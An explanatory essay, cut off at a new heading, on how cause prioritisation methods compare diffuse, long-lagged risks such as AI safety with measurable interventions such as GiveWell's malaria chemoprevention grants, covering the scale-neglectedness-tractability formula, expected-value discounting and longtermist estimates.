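# How cause prioritisation methods treat diffuse, long-lagged risks compared with measurable interventions

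## How causes are ranked, and why some risks are hard to rank

Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming or the dangers of advanced AI, to decide where the next dollar or year of work would do the most good. The standard method is to weigh how large a problem is (scale), how few resources it already receives (neglectedness) and how much of it extra resources would solve (tractability). This method developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time.

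A handful of organisations shaped cause prioritisation. GiveWell recommends charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar and have solid evidence behind them. 80,000 Hours advises people on which problems to spend their careers on. Rethink Priorities researches several causes and the methods for comparing them. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, began as a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (GiveWell, 2017). It was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

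### Comparing problems before charities

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* argues that donors should consider effectiveness before choosing a cause, because that choice limits what careful work can achieve later. Most donors choose because of a relative's illness, a good teacher or a story in the news, and consider effectiveness only afterwards. Alexander Berger, who leads the organisation, likewise argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that some problems offer systematically cheaper ways to do good than others.

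80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says that choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact more than 100 times. One such figure comes from comparing global health with social programmes in rich countries. The world's poorest people are about 20 times poorer than the poor of rich countries, so money should go about 20 times as far among them. Picking the best health programmes might add another factor of five, but that gain comes from choosing well within a cause rather than from choosing the cause itself.

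Ranking causes before programmes also has practical advantages. *Doing Prioritization Better*, a 2025 essay from Rethink Priorities, points out that there are fewer causes than programmes to compare. People who start from programmes may also compare every tropical disease they can think of and never consider AI. For speculative problems, it can be easier to judge the value of a solution than the contribution of a particular project. But the essay warns that AI safety may score as hugely important and still lack projects that are ready for funding, while global health has proven charities and supply chains for bed nets. It estimates that the organisations it surveyed devote 89% of their prioritisation effort to comparing options within one cause, 9% to comparing causes, and 2% to comparing programmes across causes.

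### The formula

A donor wants to know a problem's marginal value, the good that the next dollar would do. This can be far below the average value of the dollars already spent, because funders tend to take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

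Marginal value is hard to estimate in one step. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore breaks it into three ratios:

- **Scale** = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three ratios gives the good done per extra dollar, because the inner terms cancel. "Share of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, and "proportional increase in resources" is the denominator of the second and the numerator of the third.

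Neglectedness is the simplest of the three, since it is one divided by current spending. An extra $1 million raises a $100 million budget by 1% and a $10 billion budget by 0.01%. Coefficient Giving compares tuberculosis with cancer, which kills roughly eight times as many people but receives roughly 100 times as much research money. If deaths measure scale and the two are equally tractable, the next research dollar does about 12 times as much good against tuberculosis as against cancer.

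Analysts usually measure the scale of a health problem in life-years. A life-year is one year of healthy life gained, and using it lets them add together deaths prevented and illness relieved. 80,000 Hours attributes 8% of the world's ill health to cancer and 2.7% to malaria, which makes cancer about three times as large a problem on this measure. To compare these with problems whose main harm is not ill health, analysts need an exchange rate. In the 80,000 Hours scoring table, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point counts the same as saving a billion life-years every year. The organisation calls such conversions extremely uncertain and very sensitive to moral judgements, and any comparison of AI risk with malaria in this framework requires one.

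Tractability is the share of a problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. 80,000 Hours, which calls it solvability, once scored it qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains the switch to a percentage and gives rough values of 10% to 100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow. The percentage is an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so a project with a 10% chance of solving a whole problem scores the same as one certain to solve a tenth of it. Bed nets, which reduce malaria a little at a time, can therefore be compared directly with research on a new vaccine, which might achieve a great deal or nothing.

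### Why analysts assume logarithmic returns

People who use the formula usually assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves about as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known case for logarithmic returns. When a field contains many problems that need vastly different amounts of resources, people solve the easier ones first, and each further advance takes proportionally more. Cotton-Barratt tests the idea against fields whose budgets grew exponentially, where logarithmic returns would produce steady progress. New drug approvals in the United States fit this prediction, as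 their number rose roughly in a straight line while spending soared. Cotton-Barratt intends the argument to cover lobbying for a range of policy changes as well as research, though the examples come from science, industry and consumption.

The rule of logarithmic returns is an approximation, and Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than it predicts at the start of a field's life and lower near the end. Early returns can also be lower than predicted. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* describes logarithmic returns as an assumption for when one doesn't know a problem's structure, and gives the COVID-19 vaccine as a case where people knew more. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have supplied billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

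Other problems have returns closer to linear, like paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but in 2021 used a flatter curve for GiveWell's programmes. Doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar under logarithmic returns, but cuts it by only about 23% under the flatter curve. Neglectedness therefore matters much less for programmes that can keep expanding in the same form, and a ranking that assumes logarithmic returns everywhere will tend to undervalue them once they are well funded.

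### A worked example

Suppose a disease causes the loss of 10 million life-years worldwide each year and receives $100 million in annual funding, and that doubling that budget would remove 5% of the burden. How many life-years would another $1 million save?

It raises the budget by 1%. If every dollar of the doubling did equal work, that would buy 1% of 5% of the burden, or 5,000 life-years. Under logarithmic returns the early dollars do more than the later ones. A 1% increase is about 1.44% of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 1.01 is 0.0144), so it removes 0.072% of the burden. That is about 7,200 life-years, at about $139 each. For any small addition the general rule is:

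marginal value = (scale × tractability) ÷ (current spending × 0.693)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and appears because tractability is stated per doubling.

A diligent researcher could look up the scale and current spending in this example, but tractability has to be forecast. If experts can only place it between 0.05% and 5%, $1 million could buy anywhere from 72 life-years at $13,900 each to 7,200 at $139 each. 80,000 Hours reports that Britain's National Health Service will spend over $30,000 on a year of healthy life, so even the higher cost would be acceptable by that standard. But it is far more than the best global health charities need. 80,000 Hours cites a GiveWell figure of $3,000 to save a child's life, which works out at $60 a life-year if the child goes on to live 50 healthy years.

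Taking the expected value gives a single number without narrowing the range. If tractability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.05% and 5% on a logarithmic scale, its average is about 1.1%, and a life-year costs about $650 at that average. At the middle of the range, 0.5%, it costs $1,390. The average is higher than the middle because a small chance of high tractability contributes most of the expected benefit. For a donor who follows expected value, the decision therefore depends mostly on how plausible the optimistic end of the range is, and that end often has the least evidence.

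A range this wide is enough to change a ranking. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. It is reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only when their totals differ by at least four points, or 100-fold. In this example, uncertainty about tractability alone spans four points.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that the uncertainty is seldom much worse than this. It starts from a baseline in which doubling the resources spent on a problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and good opportunities of that kind are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources, to be 10% solved, and most problems that anyone knows how to attack should do better. Scale and neglectedness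 vary more widely in the 80,000 Hours tables, so they usually affect the ranking more than tractability does. However, the argument depends on returns being logarithmic and on some plan of attack existing, and analysts dispute how far it justifies guesses about unfamiliar problems.

Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it did in its early years because it found tractability difficult to assess. Berger explains that opportunities open and close unexpectedly. Reducing the weight is a sensible response to bad forecasts, but tractability is still one of the factors multiplied together to rank causes, so giving it less weight in effect assumes that the problems being compared are about equally solvable.

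### Diffuse harm, long lags and politics

Some problems are much harder to score than others, and three features account for much of the difference.

The scale of a problem is hard to estimate when its harm is diffuse, because losses that are spread thinly over many people or mixed with other causes are difficult to connect to their cause. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) traces this difficulty to observability, attribution and measurement. A dangerous answer from a chatbot can be copied and inspected, but a user's slow loss of confidence or growing reliance on an assistant may leave no such record. If a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, using one may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. The paper adds that these obstacles make a risk harder to detect but are not evidence that it is absent. An analyst who counts only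 traceable losses will still underestimate the problem's scale, and the formula will carry that error into the ranking.

A long lag mainly makes tractability harder to estimate. For established health programmes, analysts can use the results of past spending to estimate what share of a problem more money would solve. When it takes years to see whether the work helped, funders have to decide while that estimate is still a guess. Berger contrasts the tight feedback of bed nets with the looser feedback of policy advocacy and scientific research, and accepts that work on global catastrophic risks offers little chance to learn and adjust. Neglectedness also becomes harder to estimate, because other funders may take up the problem in the meantime. 80,000 Hours has no general method for counting that future effort.

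The link between tractability and neglectedness is weaker for political problems. The formula treats added resources as producing steady progress. Where the size of a threat depends on laws, institutions and the balance of power, progress also depends on opponents, timing and who holds office, and it may come all at once or not at all. Total spending is then a weaker guide to what the next dollar will achieve. 80,000 Hours lists political advocacy among the areas where ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely hard, because the circumstances keep shifting. It offers its three-factor method as a substitute, but that method still requires an estimate of tractability, and past campaigns are poor evidence for one when circumstances keep changing.

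AI risk can have all three features. Its harm may build up gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on systemic risks from incremental AI development, cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that AI could slowly erode economic and political structures until some trigger brings irreversible collapse. The lag is also long. Open Philanthropy began funding research centres and training in AI safety around 2015, when very few people worked on the subject. One programme it supported has since trained hundreds of researchers, over 80% of whom went on to work in the field. That is a good result for field-building, but it doesn't measure how much the risk has fallen. 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI first among the world's problems, concedes that progress there is much harder to recognise than progress in global health. The risk is also political. The leading companies are in a race that tempts them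 to cut corners, and one of the main dangers is that a government or a company uses AI to concentrate power.

Malaria has few of these features. A known parasite causes the illness, researchers can compare places that received nets with places that did not, and the work is mostly delivering a product. But the features depend on how people work on a problem as well as on the problem itself. Research on a new malaria vaccine may take many years to produce results, and some AI dangers, such as a model helping with a weapon, can be tested for in an afternoon.

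The formula does not penalise a cause for being hard to measure. It uses the expected share of a problem that more resources would solve, and any kind of evidence can inform that estimate. 80,000 Hours accepts everything from rigorous trials to speculative arguments. It starts by presuming that an intervention is not very effective and moves away from that as far as the evidence justifies, so weak evidence lowers a score without ruling the cause out. A funder who will pay only for results that trials or outcome data can confirm, as GiveWell largely does, is adding a separate rule about evidence. That rule can lead funders to optimise whatever is easiest to measure, which *Doing Prioritization Better* calls metric myopia. It also guards against overestimates, because when estimates are mostly guesswork, the causes at the top of a ranking will tend to be the ones whose value somebody has overestimated.

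## The case for funding what has been measured

The main reason to prefer measured results is that people can find out when an estimate is wrong. GiveWell works on this principle. It uses trials of health and anti-poverty programmes to estimate what each programme would achieve in a particular place, then funds those that meet its funding bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires for a grant. It publishes its models, so anyone who doubts a number can change it and see how the result changes.

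GiveWell's Top Charities are four charities with long track records. One of them, Malaria Consortium, delivers seasonal malaria chemoprevention. In places where most malaria occurs within a few months of the year, its distributors go door to door each month of that season and give young children a course of preventive drugs. GiveWell has few reservations about this programme, even compared with its other Top Charities, so it shows the method at its strongest.

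### From a trial result to a cost per life

In June 2025 GiveWell recommended $10.4 million to bring the drugs to 31 new districts of Chad and continue them in 12 others. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* (2025) sets out the calculation:

1. Reaching one child for a season costs about $8, so the grant pays for about 1.3 million seasonal courses.
2. Without the drugs, about 0.48% of these children, or 6,200, would die each year from malaria and associated causes.
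3. About 70% of those deaths, or 4,400, happen during the malaria season.
4. The drugs prevent 79% of the deaths in that season, or about 3,450.

Dividing $10.4 million by 3,450 gives about $3,000 per death averted.

The 79% is based on a review that pooled randomised trials and found 75% fewer malaria cases. GiveWell adjusts that result slightly and then assumes that deaths fall in the same proportion as cases (*Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention*, 2024). One large study of the drugs in ordinary use found a smaller drop in cases, about 25% to 55%. GiveWell does not know why, but still trusts the trials more. If the true effect in Chad were 40% and nothing else changed, averting a death would cost about $6,000.

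The death rate is much less certain than the drugs' effect. Chad has little reliable data on what children die of, and one of the two main international sources attributes more than twice as many deaths to malaria as the other. GiveWell gives the two sources equal weight. It also assumes that malaria contributes to 0.75 deaths from other causes for every death it causes directly. GiveWell puts the plausible range for the death rate at 0.1% to 0.8%. The grant's final score varies from 5 to 28 across that range, but only from 15 to 18 across the range for the drugs' effect.

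Coverage affects the cost per child because GiveWell counts only the children who receive the drugs, not everyone the campaign targets. Household surveys in Chad found average coverage of 87% to 94% in most years from 2018 to 2024, but 69% in 2019. But GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2024) notes that the surveys rely on parents and other carers to report whether a child got the drugs, and that most of the surveys it reviewed had no auditing procedure. GiveWell expects coverage to be lower in new districts at first, and assumes 77% in 2026 and 82% in 2027.

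GiveWell uses the final score to compare this grant with programmes that do other kinds of good. One unit of value is the benefit of doubling one person's consumption for a year, and averting the death of a child under five counts as 116 units. GiveWell scores each programme as a multiple of the value per dollar of giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, which is about 0.003 units. Averted child deaths alone give the Chad grant a score of 11. Adding fewer deaths among older people and higher incomes in later life raises the score to about 14, and further adjustments, some up and some down, bring it to 16.

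One of those adjustments accounts for what other funders would have done. If the Global Fund, a large international health funder, would have paid for the drugs anyway, GiveWell's money has in effect bought whatever the Global Fund did instead. GiveWell puts the chance of displacing other funders at 10% in Chad, and its *Malaria Consortium — SMC Renewals in Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Chad and Togo* gives 10% to 20% for Nigeria, 50% for Burkina Faso and 65% for Togo. The adjustment can be large even where the risk is fairly low. In a Nigerian example from GiveWell (2024), $3,000 averts 1.3 deaths before the adjustment and 1.0 after it. No trial can supply these figures, so GiveWell relies on budgets, past behaviour and conversations with the other funders.

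GiveWell also adjusts for whether a result holds elsewhere. Until recently, large campaigns took place only in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where resistance to the drugs is low. For the Karamoja region of Uganda, GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC in Karamoja, Uganda in 2024 and Nampula, Mozambique* assumes that the drugs prevent 64% of malaria deaths in the season instead of 79%.

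Because of these differences, the cost of saving a life with the same drugs varies threefold. The table gives GiveWell's estimates for grants it approved between March 2024 and January 2025.

| Country | Cost per child treated | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (excluding Borno State) | $7.29 | $3,011 |
| Burkina Faso | $10.84 | $3,328 |
| Chad | $9.84 | $4,668 |
| Togo | $12.03 | $6,736 |
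| Mozambique | $10.29 | $7,337 |
| Uganda | $13.99 | $8,998 |
| South Sudan | $24.79 | $9,499 |

Chad's figure here is higher than the $3,000 in the worked example partly because it includes the adjustment for other funders. It is also for an earlier, smaller grant, for which GiveWell assumed a lower death rate and a greater chance of displacing other funding.

GiveWell (2021), in a guide last updated in November 2025, gives an average cost of $4,000 per life saved by the malaria drugs, based on grants made from 2022 to 2024. The averages for its other Top Charities are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,500 for payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. GiveWell rounds these figures up to the nearest $500 because its models are too imprecise to show smaller differences. Additional donations can save far fewer lives per dollar than the average. In GiveWell's example,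 the first $1 million spent on nets saves 200 lives in the worst-affected areas, and another $2 million saves 250 elsewhere. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million has been spent pays $8,000 per life.

### The case against taking estimates literally

Anyone could do the same calculation for AI research, with guesses in place of the trial results. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against ranking causes this way. His argument applies even when a guess is as likely to be too low as too high.

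Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Ranking the options by estimated value alone would put the research first. Karnofsky objects that this method ignores how well people understand what they are doing, and that it would give charities a reason to announce high estimates and disclose little about their operations, since details might show that they were achieving less than they promised.

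Karnofsky's remedy is to start with a prior, a view of how good such opportunities usually are, and adjust it towards each estimate only as far as that estimate's reliability justifies. The website BeerAdvocate ranked beers this way by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88.

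Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky uses variance, a measure of how widely values are spread, to represent reliability. If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is an average of the two in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

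With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, this simplifies to the estimate divided by one plus its error variance. An estimate of 10 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 5. An estimate of 1,000 with an error variance of 1,000,000, so that a typical error is as large as the estimate, shrinks to about 0.001. If errors grow in proportion to estimates, then beyond a certain point a larger estimate has a lower adjusted value.

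The adjustment also offsets the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate in a list to be an overestimate. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) connects the two ideas but is sceptical of the adjustment as a solution. Karnofsky concedes that the prior is hard to justify. For a deworming charity, it could be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody has measured any of these. When BeerAdvocate changed the weight of its prior, its rankings changed dramatically. GiveWell therefore makes most of the adjustment informally, by preferring strong evidence of large benefits to weak evidence of far larger ones.

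A more serious problem is that the extreme shrinkage comes from using a bell curve as the prior. A bell curve with a variance of 1 makes a value of 1,000 practically impossible, so almost any evidence for such a value looks like a mistake. If a few opportunities are hundreds of times better than the typical one, the prior should have a heavy tail, so that very large values are rare but believable and large estimates shrink far less.

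A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, is a simple example. Suppose the median opportunity is worth 1 unit, one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and an estimate of 1,000 is also uncertain by a factor of ten. Applying Karnofsky's formula to the logarithms gives a median of about 32. The expected value is higher, about 119, because some very large values remain possible. With this prior, a tenfold larger claim with the same proportional error is worth more after the adjustment.

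Even under a heavy-tailed prior, a speculative estimate can shrink to a tiny fraction of its original value. If a claim of 1,000,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000 either way, the same prior reduces it to a median of about 4 and an expected value of about 43. That expected value is three times that of an opportunity about which nobody has made any claim, so the opportunity deserves interest, though the estimate gives little reason for confidence in it.

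GiveWell's own figures suggest that the value of interventions varies by multiples. For vitamin A supplement grants in December 2024, GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved ranged from $953 in Niger to $11,002 in Burkina Faso. Some of that more than tenfold spread must be error, but it occurs within one programme at one charity, and whole causes could easily differ by more. The log-normal version, which Karnofsky's post allows for, therefore seems more realistic than the bell curve. It supports steeply discounting poorly grounded estimates of the value of AI work, but not ignoring them.

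### How far measured estimates still move

GiveWell describes its cost-effectiveness figures as extremely rough and does not base recommendations on them alone. Its record shows that even well-studied estimates can be very wrong.

The charity GiveDirectly gives cash to people in extreme poverty, and researchers have tested its programme in seven independent randomised trials. When GiveWell re-examined the evidence for the first time since 2019, it concluded that the programme, which had not changed, was three to four times as cost-effective as it had believed. According to GiveDirectly, which has an obvious interest in the result, almost half of the increase came from one study in Kenya. Egger and colleagues found that every $1,000 of cash produced about $2,500 of local economic activity, much of it among neighbours who had received nothing. GiveWell had previously assumed that these neighbours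 ended up slightly worse off.

GiveWell still discounts the Kenyan result by about half. It takes off 40% for doubts about the study and another 20% to 30% for doubts about whether the effect would be as large elsewhere, and it calls the overall adjustment highly subjective. GiveWell underrated the programme for years after preliminary results from the study became public in 2019.

GiveWell had been using GiveDirectly's programme as the benchmark for all others. Raising the benchmark to match the programme's higher estimated value would have cut every other programme's score to a third or a quarter. GiveWell instead kept the benchmark near its old level and redefined it to exclude effects on neighbours and on health. GiveDirectly's programme now scores three to four on that scale, and GiveDirectly expects unpublished follow-up data to add another one or two if the results hold up.

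Other estimates have fallen. Trials of vitamin A supplements found 19% fewer deaths among young children on average, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it models. It still rates its latest grant for the supplements at 25 times the benchmark, because it can direct them to places where they are likely to do the most good.

In 2023 GiveWell staff also "red-teamed" the Top Charities, looking for faults in their own analyses, and GiveWell reports that they found several. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024) examines a separate, long-standing worry. Campaigns give drugs, nets or vitamins to many of the same children year after year, but the models assume that each year's campaign saves different children. If the most vulnerable child in a village would have died in either of two seasons without the campaign, the models count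 two lives saved instead of one.

These errors matter when a donor chooses between programmes that score 6 and 16. But a fourfold correction is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about tractability that is common for less familiar problems. GiveWell was also able to find the errors and estimate their size because it had later studies and surveys to check against.

Measurable interventions also have lags, because checking whether they work can be slow, though it usually produces an answer. GiveWell's *February 2026 Updates* (2026) reports substantial uncertainty about how well the malaria drugs work in eastern and southern Africa. GiveWell is paying for a large randomised trial, CHAMP, to test this. GiveWell (2026) expects the first results in mid- to late 2027, and any grants that follow might get drugs to children in 2028 or 2029.

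### Looking where the light is

A funder that insists on trials may favour interventions that are easy to measure over those that do the most good, since the best opportunities could be ones that nobody can test.

GiveWell's recent spending weakens the charge. GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Programmes other than its Top Charities received $303 million (71%), their first majority. Funding for the Top Charities fell by 59%, to $125 million. GiveWell attributes the shift to the Top Charities' funding needs that year and says its view of their quality has not changed, so the 71% share may not last.

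The other grants include new programmes, medical supplies, research and attempts to change policy. GiveWell is often less sure of each one, but believes that together they are the best use of an extra dollar. So it already accepts weaker evidence in return for higher expected value, at least within global health and development. Its research staff has grown from 38 to 85 in two years, and one team investigates subjects GiveWell has historically neglected, such as access to medical oxygen.

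More money has also lowered the standard a programme must meet. GiveWell tries to set its bar so that it can fund everything above it, and in 2026 it cut the bar from 8 to 6 times the benchmark. It expects the cut to allow about $90 million of grants that year that it might not otherwise have made. In June 2025, when cuts to foreign aid threatened to open large funding gaps, GiveWell had put a 40% chance on its bar for Top Charities rising to 10 times the benchmark or more by the end of 2026, but its expected funding has since grown. Coefficient Giving is also halving its bar for global health and wellbeing, though it warns that the future money it is relying on may not arrive.

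A grant at the new bar does three-quarters as much good per dollar as one at the old bar. If its benefits came in the same proportions as in the Chad example, it would cost about $8,000 per child death averted, compared with $3,000 in Chad. Most of GiveWell's grants score well above the bar, but extra money pays for the grants near it. A donor weighing AI work against global health should compare the AI work with those grants, because the best malaria programmes are more likely to be funded anyway.

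All of this search takes place within global health and development. In 2025, 39% of the money went to malaria and another 12% to vaccination. GiveWell has considerably expanded the range of interventions that have been measured, but a donor cannot learn from research on oxygen supplies or vaccination whether funding AI safety would do more good.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

No organisation publishes comparable estimates for AI safety charities. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for figures such as how much a $10 million donation to a given group would reduce the risk of extinction.

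Some of their reasons concern evidence. Michael Dickens, who has built cost-effectiveness models of speculative work, answered that nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. An analyst could make a rough estimate, but would have to make up the most uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree about those inputs, and changing them would radically change the result. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, added that the field changes too fast for estimates to stay useful. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose much of its value after an election. By contrast, GiveWell's estimate of how the malaria drugs protect people who don't take them uses a study that took about eight years from start to publication.

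Other reasons concern the market for advice. Zabel thought that AI safety probably has far fewer small and medium-sized donors who would act on published ratings. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, observed that people in a small field share opinions by word of mouth, and that few analysts are both skilled enough for this work and willing to criticise people they know. Large funders can show their analyses to their own donors, so publishing them brings little benefit and exposes the funders to criticism. The adviser Longview Philanthropy already uses cost-effectiveness estimates to guide donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety.

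Only the reasons about evidence count against AI safety as a cause. They imply that any estimate of its value has a large margin of error, so under Karnofsky's argument the estimate should be steeply discounted. The shortage of donors who would use public ratings has no bearing on whether the work is effective, and it could end.

Zabel also noted that comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities depends on moral questions, such as how much future people matter, and on guesses about how many of them there will be. Neither better data nor more donors would remove this difficulty. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would do under several stated sets of assumptions, so that donors could choose the set closest to their own views. Dickens doubted the numbers but wanted people to produce more of them, and pointed to models that the forecaster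 Nuño Sempere had built in 2021. In April 2026, on the same page as Trazzi's question, Austin reported that he and Marcus Abramovitch had published one such analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. He said Manifund had no others in preparation.

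## The case for ranking by size and neglect, which puts AI first

A donor who does not insist on measured results can rank causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, using whatever evidence there is. 80,000 Hours has worked this way for more than 15 years, and its top priority has changed several times. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd explains each change in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026).

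### From global health to AI

The search began in 2009 with a comparison between poverty at home and abroad. About 800 million people live on roughly $1,000 a year, 20 times as many as live in poverty in the United States. All foreign aid comes to less than $200 billion a year, while the United States spends $1.7 trillion on welfare for its own residents. Health looked like a good way to help because cheap treatments had already saved many lives. Oral rehydration therapy and similar work cut annual deaths from diarrhoea by 3 million, more than the roughly 2 million people a year killed by wars and political famines in the twentieth century. In one large set of health programmes, the best did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median, though errors in the original analysis had inflated the top result.

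Having found gaps that large, Todd and his colleagues looked for larger ones. Factory farming seemed to affect far more individuals and receive far less money, about $400 million a year from philanthropists. Todd says it kills around a trillion animals a year, but the range in the supporting note from 80,000 Hours, 400 billion to 3 trillion, covers all the vertebrates that people kill, most of them for food. The problem also looked solvable. Campaigns costing about $85 million over ten years persuaded hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They have kept about a billion hens out of cages, at less than nine cents each. The campaign figures come from a staff member at Coefficient Giving, which paid for the campaigns and is 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

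Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute then argued that people not yet born should count too. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today matter, but far worse if future generations matter too, because there won't be any. This reasoning made existential risks the priority. 80,000 Hours concluded that climate change will do enormous damage but probably won't end civilisation, and that it already attracts far more money than pandemic prevention.

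Pandemics therefore ranked higher. 80,000 Hours began warning about them in 2014, six years before COVID-19, which probably killed more than 20 million people. An engineered disease could be much worse. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 13.7% chance that a pandemic or biological weapon would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 2.2% chance that climate change would.

AI moved to the top in about 2016, the year a program beat the best human players at Go. Two years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted this would take a decade. Todd expected AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and perhaps much faster, since AI systems could help build better ones. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Yet only about 1,000 people research how to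 keep AI systems under control and acting as intended, and only tens work directly on preventing people from using AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours now puts these two AI problems and engineered pandemics at the top of its list, nearly tied, with factory farming and global health in the group below.

Todd thinks working on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as valuable as working on global health. In a note on this figure, 80,000 Hours reasons that if the two problems were equally large and tractable, and AI risk received 1% as much money, logarithmic returns would make the next dollar 100 times as valuable when spent on AI risk. Counting future generations would raise the figure. AI risk's lower tractability would reduce it, as would correcting for the tendency of extreme estimates to be exaggerated. 80,000 Hours does not calculate how far these adjustments cancel out, so the final figure of 100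 is a judgement.

### Why counting future people makes the problem so large

The longtermist argument about scale has three steps:

1. Future people count. If someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, the injury matters just as much if it happens in 100 years.
2. There may be very many of them.
3. Some choices people make now affect whether they will live, and how well.

Bostrom (2003) illustrated the second step with numbers in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology, even though each second of delay in settling those stars loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could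 cause last for years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use a main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, but they also test the argument with a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate assumes 10 billion people a century for a million years, with humanity never leaving Earth. The larger estimates depend on small chances of enormous populations. For example, a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years would by itself multiply the restricted estimate by 100.

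The third step is the hardest, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some conditions last once they begin. Extinction is permanent, and a civilisation that survives its present dangers may last a very long time, so an action that changes the odds of extinction has lasting effects. The same reasoning applies to actions that change the odds of an AI system taking control, or of a dictator using AI to make a regime permanent.

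For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That $1 billion would then cut the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 would cut it by one in a trillion. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ people gives 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on malaria nets. The table compares the AI result with their results for other risks.

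| Expected future people | AI: lives per $100 | Pandemics: lives per $100 | Asteroids: lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

On the bottom row, nets do better than asteroid detection, which has the best data of the three, and slightly better than pandemic prevention. The pandemic figure is deliberately cautious because it assumes broad spending on health systems. AI still beats nets by a factor of 4,000, but only because of the assumed 0.1% and 1%. The 0.1% is well below the 1% to 10% that experts tend to give. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for the value of AI safety work.

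The calculations also depend on the assumptions that a larger population of people with good lives is better, and that a donor should follow expected value even when the chances are tiny. Bostrom notes that someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway may consider extinction about as serious as poverty or disease, unless people alive today could live long enough to enjoy the far future.

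### Why few people pay to prevent distant harm

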